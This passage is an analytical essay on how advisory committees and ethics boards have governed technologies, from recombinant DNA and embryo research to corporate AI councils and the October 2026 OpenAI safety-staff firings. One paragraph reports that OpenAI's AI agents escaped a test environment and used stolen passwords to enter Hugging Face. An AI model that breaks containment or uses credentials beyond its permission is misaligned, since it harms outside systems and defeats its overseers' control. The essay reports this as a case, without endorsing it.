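Nobody has traced an outbreak of disease to the kind of experiment that worried the scientists at Asilomar. Strict containment was probably not the reason, at least for one laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*, because the harm still did not appear after NIH relaxed its precautions. In January 1980 NIH lowered the physical containment requirements for some experiments with that strain, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982), and about 80 percent of all studies used it. This is weaker evidence about more dangerous organisms, for which NIH kept tighter rules.

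The early fears were therefore mostly unfounded, but acting on them did fairly little harm. The scientists lost some time and spent money on secure laboratories, but the guidelines were easy to change once the evidence improved. This fits Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct.

On December 29, 1978, the RAC gained 14 members, six of whom were not biologists, under a new rule in NIH's guidelines. The rules were relaxed about a year later. The lay members did not keep them tight out of fear, though six people could not have outvoted the rest of the committee.

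#### The trial in which Jesse Gelsinger died

In the 1980s the RAC also began to review gene therapy, in which doctors put working genes into patients. In December 1995 it considered a trial at the University of Pennsylvania for OTC deficiency, a liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. The severe form often kills newborn boys. The researchers wanted to use a modified cold virus to carry a working gene into the liver. They planned to test this on adults who had a mild form or were healthy carriers. A bioethicist at the university had advised them that the parents of dying babies could not freely consent.

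Two reviewers on the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), specialists in genetics, thought the proposed trial was too risky for people whose condition was under control. They also objected to injecting the virus directly into the liver. The researchers agreed to inject it into the bloodstream instead, and the RAC approved the trial. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which also had to approve it, later had them switch back to injecting the virus into the liver, and nobody told the RAC.

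Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old who was managing his condition with drugs and a strict diet, died on September 17, 1999, four days after his injection. The virus had set off a massive immune reaction, and his organs failed.

Nearly four years beforehand, the reviewers correctly warned that the trial put fairly healthy people in serious danger. They deserve less credit on the route of injection, because the virus would also have reached the liver and other organs through the bloodstream, so changing the route might not have saved him. The RAC as a whole deserves less credit than its reviewers, because it heard their objections and voted for the trial anyway.

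#### How the RAC lost its power and closed

By 1999 the RAC no longer had the power to stop the trial. In July 1996 NIH had proposed abolishing the committee and leaving the approval of gene therapy to the FDA, which already had the legal authority. After public comment, NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996) set out a compromise that November. According to a later NIH notice, the RAC would keep discussing novel experiments in public but would stop approving individual ones, and would shrink from 25 members to 15.

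The RAC approved Gelsinger's trial while it still had its vote, so this change is hard to blame for his death. The stronger criticism is that NIH weakened the RAC during the trial, which left the committee poorly placed to follow up its own concerns. The FDA later alleged that earlier volunteers had shown liver reactions serious enough to halt the trial, and that the consent form did not mention that monkeys had died in related experiments. A committee that reviews a plan once cannot catch problems like these, because most of them arise after the review.

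After the death, NIH gave the RAC a somewhat larger role by requiring researchers to complete its public review before they enrolled anyone, but the committee still had no veto. In 2014 the Institute of Medicine advised NIH to keep individual reviews only for exceptional trials. Four years later, the heads of NIH and the FDA argued that the risks of gene therapy were no longer unusual enough to need special oversight. NIH ended the reviews in 2019 and turned the RAC into a broader committee on emerging biotechnology.

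Their argument was reasonable, because the FDA had approved its first gene therapies in 2017 and two agencies were reading many of the same plans. But the FDA reviews trials mostly in private, to protect companies' secrets, while the RAC had met in public. Closing the RAC removed some duplication and also the main place where outsiders could hear experts argue about a trial before it began.

### The Warnock Committee

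The birth in 1978 of Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), raised the question of what scientists could do with human embryos in the laboratory. In July 1982 the British government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend policies. Its terms of reference covered the "social, ethical and legal implications" as well as the science (Hansard, 1984). This was a much wider task than the one NIH first gave the RAC. A minister told the House of Lords that the members reflected "lay, professional and religious interests" (Hansard, 1984).

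The committee's 16 members disagreed strongly about research on embryos. Three opposed all of it in a formal dissent. The majority wanted to allow research but accepted that the public would not tolerate it without a clear limit. Anne McLaren, the committee's developmental biologist, identified a point where the limit could be set. At about 14 or 15 days, an embryo develops the primitive streak, a line of cells that marks the future axis of the body. After that it can normally no longer split into twins, so one could argue that this is when a distinct individual begins.

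The committee proposed a limit of 14 days. Embryos develop continuously, so there was no biological reason the limit had to be exactly 14 days. There were philosophical and legal reasons to set some limit, but they could not have determined the number either. A limit in days also suits a criminal law, because an inspector can count days without deciding what an embryo is. Although the members never agreed on the moral question, their limit is the best example among these committees of combining technical and social expertise.

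Parliament put the limit into the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 and created the licensing body that Warnock had recommended, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). Cave (2023), in *The Warnock Report on Human Fertilisation and Embryology (1984)*, notes that the legislation remained in force in amended form and that the HFEA survived several proposals to abolish or merge it. A parliamentary committee that reviewed the Act in 2005 found Warnock's foundations sound, but one of its members wrote in BioNews that the Act and the HFEA had not kept pace with changes in medicine and social attitudes.

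#### Whether the rule was ever tested

The 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory has lasted for decades, but this is weak evidence that it is a good rule, because for much of that time scientists had no reason to break it. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics points out that for more than 25 years they had no prospect of keeping an embryo alive in the laboratory for that long. In 2016, two research teams published methods that kept embryos alive for almost 14 days, and both stopped their experiments just before the limit.

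Warnock's rule has faced a real test only since 2016, and it has held. Part of Warnock's achievement was to set the rule before anyone had a career or a company that depended on breaking it. The committee also partly avoided Collingridge's problem of knowing too little at an early stage, because it based the rule on a known fact about embryos rather than a guess about what researchers would discover.

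#### Proposals to change it

In November 2024 the HFEA concluded that the limit should be longer. According to BioNews, it wanted researchers to be able to apply, case by case, to grow embryos for up to 28 days. Parliament would have to change the law to allow this. The Act also bans research once the primitive streak appears, if that happens before the time limit, so a 28-day limit would have almost no effect unless Parliament changed that clause too.

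The HFEA asked for looser rules, which is unusual for a regulator, but it did consider objections. Its chief executive, Peter Thompson, mentions people who oppose all embryo research and others who want scientists to learn more from the first 14 days before going further. Extending the 14-day limit could help researchers understand miscarriage and congenital disorders, many of which begin in the third and fourth weeks.

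The Nuffield Council, an independent ethics body, also took up the question. Its work included a *Citizens’ Summit to explore public views on future of the ‘14-day rule’* (2026), in which 110 people took part. In December 2026 the Council recommended a limit of 30 days. Parliament has not acted. An opinion article in PoliticsHome complains that the government has never formally answered the HFEA's 2023 proposals for modernising the Act. Minutes from the HFEA (2026) record two government bills of interest to it that year, but neither seems to be mainly about embryo research.

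In *Why we should not extend the 14-day rule* (2021), Blackshaw and Rodger argue that supporters of an extension list its possible benefits without engaging with Warnock's reasons for the limit, and that those reasons still hold. This seems to me the hardest objection to answer. Scientists have learned nothing since 1984 that changes when the primitive streak appears, but they could now gain more by going past it. If that gain justifies extending the limit, it may justify extending it again when somebody can grow an embryo for 40 days.

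Supporters can reply that the limit was always a compromise between the value of research and respect for the embryo, so a large change in the value of research should count. Warnock's committee did weigh the benefits of research. But supporters who argue this should also say what would justify stopping at 28 or 30 days.

The rule can be revised, but the process is slow. Ten years after the limit began to matter in practice, Britain has detailed proposals but has not changed the law. The delay is a real burden on researchers, though a rule on a question like this probably should be harder to change than NIH's guidelines on bacteria.

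### What a licensing power adds to advice

A British laboratory needs a licence from the HFEA before researching human embryos, and working without one is a crime. The authority can refuse a project, attach conditions, inspect the laboratory, and withdraw the licence if something goes wrong. Even at its strongest, the RAC could only advise NIH to approve or reject a plan, and its rules bound only institutions that took NIH money. The 1973 data committee left enforcement mainly to the courts and did not propose an agency to license databases. A licensing agency could have asked what the citizenship database was for before the government changed it.

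A licensing authority also learns from experience. It deals with the same laboratories year after year, so it can notice when a promised result fails to appear, whereas a committee that writes one report never sees how its advice works out.

A permanent regulator has drawbacks as well. Applications take time and inspectors cost money. The regulator can also grow close to the people it regulates or develop an interest in having more to regulate. Right To Life UK, which campaigns against embryo research, accuses the HFEA of ignoring a consultation in which most respondents opposed a longer limit. But those responses may not represent public opinion, because people choose whether to answer a consultation and campaigns can mobilise their supporters. The HFEA relied on other evidence that the public would support an extension with strong regulation. Still, if it did not mean to count the answers,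 it should have said clearly what it wanted from them.

Licensing suits some technologies better than others. Few laboratories grow human embryos, so an inspector can visit all of them. By 1973 thousands of organisations kept personal records on computers, and licensing them all would have required an enormous agency. Giving people rights they could enforce in court may have been the only practical way to regulate these organisations, even though courts usually act late.

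### The case against lay members

Warnock's committee wanted the licensing authority to have a lay chair and substantial lay membership. The 1990 Act bars doctors and embryo researchers from chairing the HFEA and limits them to half of the other seats. This prevents the profession from regulating itself, but it also puts people in charge who cannot independently check much of what the scientists tell them.

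Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, makes a version of this criticism in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*. She asks how the public knows about the benefits of a longer limit, and answers, "Because scientists tell them." She argues that scientists once promised embryonic stem cells would cure all manner of diseases, and that those promises now look exaggerated. The same scientists stand to gain most from a change. If she is right, lay people may make a decision more legitimate without adding much independent judgment.

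The history of the RAC also gives the critics some support. The reviewers who saw the danger in the Pennsylvania trial were geneticists, and they saw it because they knew the disease and the virus. A lay member would probably have needed their help.

Norah Fogarty, an embryo researcher at King's College London, replies in the same collection that the 14-day rule is "an ethical question for society, not a scientific one". She is mostly right about where to draw the line. But her reply does not fully answer Smajdor, because the ethical judgment depends partly on how likely the benefits are, and the public gets that estimate from researchers.

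A better reply to Smajdor's objection is that scientists also depend on other people's claims. An embryologist knows little about how a court will read a statute, and Ware's committee of data managers and professors began with little sense of urgency about their own subject. A year of questioning witnesses who disagreed with one another changed their minds. Lay members can learn in the same way if they have time, staff, and access to experts with different interests. The objection applies most strongly to people who hear the case once, over a few days, and is weaker against members of a licensing authority, who serve for years and can compare the benefits researchers promised in their applications with what they later published.

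## Company advisory boards and in-house social research

A company can take advice on its products from a board of outsiders or from its own researchers. These advisers can see things that a public committee usually can't, such as products months before release, unpublished error rates, and records of what users do. People without this access mostly learn about such things through leaks or court orders.

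The company also chooses the advisers, pays for the work, decides whether to follow the advice, and can close the board or cancel the research. Parliament created Britain's embryo regulator by statute, but the four boards below had no statutory basis, and Google closed its board with a short blog post.

| Board | Members | Access | Publishing | What happened when members objected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
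| Google's AI council, 2019 | Eight, chosen by Google | A draft policy on face recognition (planned) | Google planned to publish a summary | Google closed it before it met |
| DeepMind Health's reviewers, 2016–18 | Nine at first, chosen by the company | Broad, with no confidentiality agreements | The panel had to publish a report every year | The company replied in public, then closed the panel when Google took over its main product |
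| Axon's ethics board, from 2018 | 11 in 2019, chosen by Axon | Products in development | The board published reports | Axon accepted its advice in 2019 and overrode it in 2022 |
| OpenAI's well-being council, from 2025 | Eight, chosen by OpenAI | Briefings on planned features | Its main objection came out through the press | OpenAI shelved the feature after staff and investors objected too |

### Google's council

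Google announced its AI ethics council on March 26, 2019, to advise on problems such as face recognition and biased algorithms. Within a week one member had declined the invitation and staff were petitioning against another, according to BloombergQuint's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry*. The member they opposed was the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. In an open letter quoted in Kowitt's *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with 'Anti-LGBTQ' Views Off A.I. Council* (2019), staff called her views "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant". On April 4 Google added a note to its original announcement, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), saying the council "can't function as we wanted".

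Adams reports in *Google Terminates AI Ethics Council After One Week* that Google's AI ethics council was due to meet four times that year. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist on the council, writes in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* (2019) that the members would have spent a whole day at the first meeting looking for weaknesses in a face recognition policy Google had drafted. Losing that review mattered because a company can change a draft far more easily than a product.

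The staff's complaint was reasonable, since face recognition could affect some of the groups they thought she opposed. But a council with no conservatives would have struggled to persuade many Americans that it was fair. Google could have had this argument before the announcement if it had asked its staff about the list of members. Instead, the council failed for lack of legitimacy before anyone could judge the quality of its advice.

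### DeepMind Health's reviewers

DeepMind, an AI company that Google bought in 2014, began working with the Royal Free hospital trust in London in 2015. Its app, Streams, alerted doctors and nurses to patients with sudden kidney damage, using a standard National Health Service formula and no AI. When the company launched DeepMind Health in 2016, it set up a panel of independent reviewers, including the editor of a medical journal, a kidney specialist, a venture capitalist and a former member of Parliament.

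These reviewers had more freedom than the members of any other board described here. They signed no non-disclosure agreements and could hire outside experts of their choice at DeepMind's expense. They used the money to commission a legal opinion on data use and studies of how clinical staff worked with the app. According to DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018), the company's only condition was that they publish an annual report. In *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health* (2017), Suleyman and King, who ran the health business, said they had picked people "who could be angry and critical". The executive director of the Royal Statistical Society told the Science Media Centre that other companies should copy the arrangement.

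The panel's first report covered a deal that had given DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients without their consent. The reviewers agreed that the original agreement lacked clarity but found no breach of contract, while Britain's data protection regulator found the deal illegal, according to ITPro's *Review agrees that DeepMind-NHS deal "lacked clarity"*. The two findings are compatible because a deal can comply with its contract and still break the law, but a patient who read only the panel's conclusion would have been too reassured.

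The reviewers were better at foreseeing how the public would react. Digital Health's *DeepMind Health told to change its public perception* (2017) reports that they found no sign that DeepMind shared patient data with Google, but warned that people would suspect it anyway and that this suspicion could "delay or undermine" useful work. Lovett's *Independent review of DeepMind raises questions over company's business model, monopoly threat* reports that a year later they questioned the company's business model, its relationship with Google's parent, Alphabet, and its potential to become a monopoly. They also wrote 12 principles, including reasonable profits and systems that work with competitors' products, and DeepMind agreed to let the reviewers judge it against these principles every year.

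In June 2018, Dominic King replied to DeepMind Health's panel of independent reviewers in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, writing that its "robust challenges make us better". That November, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google and that the panel would close. Critics accused DeepMind of breaking a promise to keep its health work separate from Google. The reviewers had identified the right problem and had strong powers to investigate and publish, but they had no say over who owned the company.

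### Axon's ethics board

Axon, which makes police body cameras and the Taser stun gun, formed its advisory board in April 2018. The 11 members knew about AI, computer science, privacy, policing, civil liberties and public policy, according to Government Technology's *Axon Decides Against Facial Recognition for Body Cameras*. The Policing Project at New York University, which works on how the public can govern the police, staffed the board and published its conclusions. That gave the members some help independent of Axon's managers.

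After a year of work, the board advised Axon not to develop face matching, which compares a face with a database to identify the person. Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board* explains that the technology was not reliable enough for body cameras, particularly because it worked better on some races and genders than on others. The members also set conditions for any future system, as Biometric Update's *Axon pledges not to add facial biometrics to body cameras* describes. They would not endorse one that users could customise completely, and they wanted no city to adopt one without an open, democratic process. These conditions combine technical and social expertise, because accuracy tests don't measure whether a city's residents accept being scanned.

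Axon agreed, but its chief executive, Rick Smith, told reporters only that the company would not sell face matching on body cameras "at this time", according to Complex. The board's members had themselves only begun to discuss whether such a use could ever be justified, according to the Policing Project's *Leading producer of police body cameras agrees to keep face recognition off its products*.

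In 2022 Axon's AI ethics board voted 8 to 4 against a small police trial of drones carrying Tasers. Then a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and within days Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings. Nine of the board's 12 members resigned, and Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, paused the project. The publicity stopped him, at least for a while, after the vote had failed to. But members can resign in protest only once, and Axon then set up a new advisory council.

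Face recognition returned in December 2025, when police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that checked faces against a watch list of about 7,000 people. Smith called the test early field research and said that accuracy had improved. The test doesn't clearly break the 2019 promise, because the promise included the words "at this time" and the board itself had said "yet". But better accuracy meets only part of what the board asked for. Barry Friedman, a former board member who founded the Policing Project, told the Associated Press he worried that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate.

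### OpenAI's well-being council

OpenAI introduced its *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) in October, after consulting researchers informally on matters such as parental controls. The members study how technology affects emotions and mental health. OpenAI asked them to advise, ask questions and help define healthy use of its products, but it kept the power to make decisions.

That same month the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults who had proved their age. When OpenAI briefed the council on this "adult mode" in January 2026, every member opposed it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. They expected some users to become emotionally dependent and minors to get round the age check. One warned that OpenAI might build a "sexy suicide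 coach".

The company's own figures supported the point about minors. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reported that the age check mistook minors for adults about 12 percent of the time, and that about 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week. If that rate held for all of them, the check would have let in about 12 million minors a week. Outsiders could not have calculated this until the figures leaked. An engineer might have considered 88 percent accuracy a decent start, but seeing why it was inadequate required some knowledge of teenagers.

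OpenAI shelved ChatGPT's adult mode in March 2026, as the council wanted, but the council's influence on that decision is less clear. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) lists staff, investors and advisors as opponents, but heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* says that criticism from investors and internal resistance were reportedly decisive. The feature also promised little revenue, and the company kept its plan for about two months after the vote. Because OpenAI did not release the feature, the predicted harms are untested, and the council's warning belongs with those that may have prevented harm.

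### What Meta's researchers found about teenagers

In-house researchers can go further than a board because they can question users and match the answers to what those users saw. Most of what the public knows about this work at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, comes from documents that former employee Frances Haugen gave to the Wall Street Journal in 2021 and from later leaks and lawsuits.

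In 2019 the researchers interviewed 40 teenagers and surveyed about 2,500 in the United States and Britain. Among those who reported suicidal thoughts, 13 percent of the British users and 6 percent of the Americans traced them to Instagram. Meta later replied that this was about 1 percent of everyone surveyed. In another set of findings, 32 percent of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Meta pointed out that for 11 of the 12 problems covered, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the affected girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

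Both replies are fair. The surveys also asked teenagers what caused their feelings, which people are bad at judging. But 1 percent of so many teenagers is still a large number, and the averages don't help girls for whom the app makes things worse.

A 2021 survey of about 238,000 Instagram users asked about events in the previous seven days rather than causes. Among those aged 13 to 15, 13 percent said they had received unwanted sexual advances. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who had returned to Meta as a consultant, told its leaders that their usual safety statistics missed this. Those statistics measured how often people saw posts that broke the rules, but a message can upset a 14-year-old without breaking any. Meta correctly replied that the survey and the statistics measure different things, as Béjar had also argued.

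In the study with the most informative design, from 2023–24, researchers surveyed 1,149 teenagers and then examined what Instagram had shown them over three months. For the 223 who often felt bad about their bodies after using the app, content close to promoting eating disorders made up 10.5 percent of what they saw, compared with 3.3 percent for the others. The researchers said this could not establish which came first. Unhappy teenagers may look for such posts, or the posts may make them unhappy. Both could also happen, since a recommendation system could easily respond to teenagers' interest in such posts by showing them more, which may make them unhappier.

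An experiment can separate these explanations, and Meta began one in 2020. In a project called Mercury, it worked with the survey company Nielsen to study people who gave up Facebook for a week. Participants reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and said that the method was flawed because participants already believed bad things about Facebook from the news. This objection is serious, since participants knew they had quit Facebook and their beliefs about it could have influenced their answers. The obvious response was to run a better experiment, which only Meta could easily have done at scale.

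#### What Meta did, and what juries decided

Meta responded to some of this work. In 2021 it let users hide like counts, although its own tests had found little effect on well-being, and that September it paused plans for a children's version of Instagram, two weeks after the first leaks. In 2024 it began moving teenagers into accounts that are private by default. The leaks may have had more effect than the research itself, since the surveys were already two years old when they leaked.

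In March 2026 two juries found against Meta. One in New Mexico ordered it to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law. Another, in Los Angeles, found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman who had used their apps since childhood, and awarded her a total of $6 million. Meta said it would appeal. Lawyers in both cases used Meta's internal documents. The verdicts concern what Meta knew and how it treated its users, and they don't establish how much of the rise in teenage depression is due to Instagram.

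### Two lists of language model risks

In 2021, before most people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT, two groups with members inside AI companies described what could go wrong with language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with colleagues including Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's team on AI ethics. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, listed 21 risks in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*.

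Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google staff. She set conditions for agreeing, and in December 2020 the company ended her employment. Google said it had accepted her resignation, but she said she was fired. Google dismissed Mitchell two months later, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. DeepMind published its list without a similar dispute.

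Nearly all the entries are warnings, not forecasts. The table gives the outcomes of eight of them.

| Risk | Which list | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| False statements cause harm in law or medicine | Weidinger and colleagues | Occurred |
| People treat a model as a person and trust it too much | Both | Occurred |
| Models reveal private data they learned from | Both | Occurred in tests |
| Models help with fraud and cyberattacks | Weidinger and colleagues | Occurred |
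| Cheap text makes disinformation more effective | Both | The text appeared, but its effect is hard to test |
| Training has a large carbon cost | Both | One prominent figure was far too high, though total energy use grew |
| Ever larger models lead research down a false path | Bender, Gebru and colleagues | Looks wrong for what models can do |
| Creative work loses its value | Weidinger and colleagues | Disputed, and hard to separate from other causes |

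The first four are fairly clear. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The same year, researchers got ChatGPT to reproduce thousands of passages from its training data, some with personal details, by asking it to repeat one word forever. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations.

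The warning about misplaced trust is the most impressive, because so much has followed from such trust. By late 2025 several families had sued AI companies over the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots, and OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users, or more than a million people, showed signs of planning suicide. The estimate doesn't show that the chatbot caused their distress. The idea was also old. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, who later sat on the 1973 data committee, noticed that people confided in his very simple chatbot ELIZA even when they knew how it worked.

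In their environmental warning, Bender, Gebru and colleagues repeated an earlier estimate that developing one model had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Google researchers later put the figure 88 times lower, at about 3 tonnes. Google had an interest in a low number, but it also had the records. One of Google's complaints about the paper was that it ignored recent gains in efficiency, and on that point the company seems to have been right. The broader concern still held up, because companies used the gains to train and run far more models.

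Bender, Gebru and colleagues were weakest at anticipating what the models would be able to do. They asked whether researchers would learn anything from models that passed language tests by manipulating linguistic form, or would only be misled. This was a question rather than a forecast, but a reader would probably not have guessed from it that in 2025 models built on the same approach would earn gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. As with the 1982 mail report, the experts were right about several effects of a technology but misjudged its growth.

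Neither list includes a model that breaks into another company's computers without being told to. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen passwords to enter Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, according to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. It may be unfair to expect this of lists about systems that produce text, but DeepMind researchers, including Weidinger, did discuss in a separate 2021 paper how language models that act for their users might pursue the wrong goal.

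A list of 21 broad risks will include many that come true, almost regardless of the forecasters' skill. Collecting so many problems on one page early still deserves credit. A ranking would have been more useful to a product manager in 2021, but neither paper identified the two or three risks to work on first.

### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, the press reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Their work was mainly technical, but Korbak and Balesni also dealt with outside groups. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and was investigating the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI's request. Balesni worked with other companies on keeping models monitorable, meaning that people can still spot signs of trouble by reading a model's written reasoning.

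OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told Forlini, for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns.

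On October 22, the Wall Street Journal reported that security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set messages to disappear in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) summarises that report and adds that OpenAI did not consider Signal an approved app, though its use was not the only reason for the firings. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), the company suspected a leak of model designs.

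The researchers answered in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied leaking to the press and said that they had dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required. Each case is different:

- Korbak says a manager told him that the reason was how he communicated with METR. The letter argues that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was still writing its rules while it went on.
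- Balesni says that senior leaders knew about his work with other companies, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do, and that when she opened a sensitive message by accident she told the executive within minutes.

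The accounts conflict most directly on whether the rules were clear. Both sides could be partly right if OpenAI had firm rules on approved apps but none on what to tell an investigator it had invited in. Using disappearing messages weakens the researchers' position because it destroyed a record that could have cleared them. Wang's case fits poorly with the theory that the company was punishing contact with outsiders, since by her own account the stated reason involved an inbox. But OpenAI has published neither the policies nor the findings, so outsiders can't check its account.

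Whatever the reason for the firings, other employees who can't tell which conversations are allowed will probably have fewer of them. The letter asks OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups, which the company could do without conceding anything about the firings. It also asks OpenAI to keep Altman's September 12 promise to give independent evaluators lasting access like that of employees. By late October the company said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

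The dispute had precedents. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the company's communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what researchers could publish about risks. KFGO reports that in early 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive who had opposed adult mode. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false".

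### The case for confidential advice

Companies have good reasons to want private advice. An adviser can't improve an unreleased product without seeing it, and competitors want to see it too. Leaks are a real threat. In October 2026, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. People also speak more frankly when they don't expect to be quoted in the press, and a manager may find it easier to drop a bad idea if nobody outside the company has heard of it.

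Meta's researchers asked difficult questions, and their findings became evidence against the company in court. A rival that never surveyed teenagers would have had no such documents. If companies conclude from Meta's experience that research is a legal risk, they will do less of it, and the public will know less.

A company can protect its designs without hiding the advice it receives. DeepMind's reviewers had broad access, signed no confidentiality agreements and published every year, and there is no sign that they gave away a trade secret. Axon's board published its reasons for opposing face matching while Axon still had products in development. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging how good the advice was. Without a leak, outsiders would not know that OpenAI's council had voted against adult mode. A company could cite such a council to reassure the public while ignoring everything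 it said.

The argument about legal risk is harder to answer, because publishing more would increase that risk. But a company gains by not doing the research only if nobody else can do it either. The European Union's Digital Services Act partly changes this by letting approved researchers request data from the largest platforms to study risks to society. They can examine what a platform has recorded about its users, but not products it hasn't released.

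## Placing social scientists in laboratories and technologists in government

Embedded staff can be present while people are still making the important choices about a technology, whereas outside researchers usually get to study it afterward. A social scientist might spend three months in a laboratory asking why the team prefers one material to another, and a software engineer might spend a year advising a senator, though neither can usually decide anything alone.

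### The genome project's ethics programme

In October 1988 James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, was running the National Institutes of Health's part of the Human Genome Project, which aimed to read the complete human DNA sequence. According to *Self-Critical Federal Science*, he answered a reporter's question at a press conference by setting aside, on his own authority, 3 to 5 percent of the budget to study the project's effects on society. The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) runs the resulting programme. Jean McEwen, who later directed it, wrote that it began "almost as an afterthought" (NHGRI 2014).

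The programme is known as ELSI, for "ethical, legal and social implications". It began in 1990 with 3 percent of the institutes' genome budget and received 5 percent in 1991, which Congress made the legal minimum in 1993, as Dolan, Lee and Cho recount in *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (2022). Because the share is fixed, the ethics money grows with the science money. ELSI funding rose from $1.57 million in 1990 to $23.53 million in 2023, the latter figure from ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024).

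But a fixed share isn't based on the size of the problem. Troy Duster, a sociologist who briefly led the programme's working group, thought 5 percent was absurdly low because scientists were learning to diagnose genetic diseases much faster than doctors were learning to treat them. He asked whether the split should be 50:50 instead.

Most of the money went to academics who stayed in their own universities, so the programme's social research was more often done alongside the scientific work than within it. The working group was closer to the centre of the programme. Its members came from law, ethics, genetics and medicine, and it set up its own task forces on privacy and insurance. In early 1996 Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed its plan for an anthology on behavioural genetics, and its chair, the law professor Lori Andrews, resigned in protest. Collins denied that he had stopped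 the group from expressing opinions, but said its autonomy was limited because it was "not a free-standing commission". An outside review then found the group's mandate too broad for any single body. The remaining members resigned, and the groups that replaced it mostly advised on grants.

#### Genetic discrimination

The programme's best-known concern was genetic discrimination, in which an insurer or employer treats people worse because of their genes. Someone who carries a gene for a disease that starts in middle age may be healthy for decades, but could still lose a job or insurance if an employer or insurer learned the test result. In January 1991 a workshop made preventing such discrimination one of the programme's four priorities for policy research. Congress passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act in 2008, and Dolan and colleagues count it among the results of the programme's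 research.

*Polygenic risk scores in the clinic* explains that the Act covers most health insurance and employment, but not life, disability or long-term care insurance. It also finds little documentation that genetic discrimination is widespread. Life insurance has been examined most carefully, in *Genetic discrimination and life insurance* (Joly, Ngueng Feze and Simard, 2013), which reviews more than 20 years of studies. Drawing on that review, *Genetics and Personal Insurance* reports that documented refusals and higher premiums involve only a few well-known inherited conditions. These appear in adulthood, and people who carry the gene are very likely to develop them.

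So the harm was real, but it may have been much smaller than people feared. The 2008 Act may not be the main reason, because life insurers, which it doesn't cover, are known to have used genetic tests only in scattered cases. If only the law had been holding insurers back, life insurers should have used the tests freely. This evidence is weak, since European countries and some American states restrict life insurers too. Insurers may also have had little to gain while few people had taken a test that predicted much. That could change with polygenic risk scores, which add up the small effects of many genes and could apply to almost anyone.

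People had worried about genetic discrimination since the late 1980s, before the programme began, and the National Academy of Sciences and the Office of Technology Assessment had discussed ethical issues while the genome project was still a plan. Like the 1973 data committee, the programme deserves more credit for developing a known concern into policy than for discovering it.

Warnings of this kind can do harm. Some people avoid genetic tests, counselling or research because they fear discrimination, and some of them presumably miss treatment that would have helped. Critics quoted by Dolan and colleagues use the term "ethics hype" for cases where researchers who study possible harms exaggerate them and the public acts on the exaggeration. The fear of discrimination might have spread without the programme, so it's hard to say how much of this harm the programme caused.

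#### Whether the programme only won acceptance for genetics

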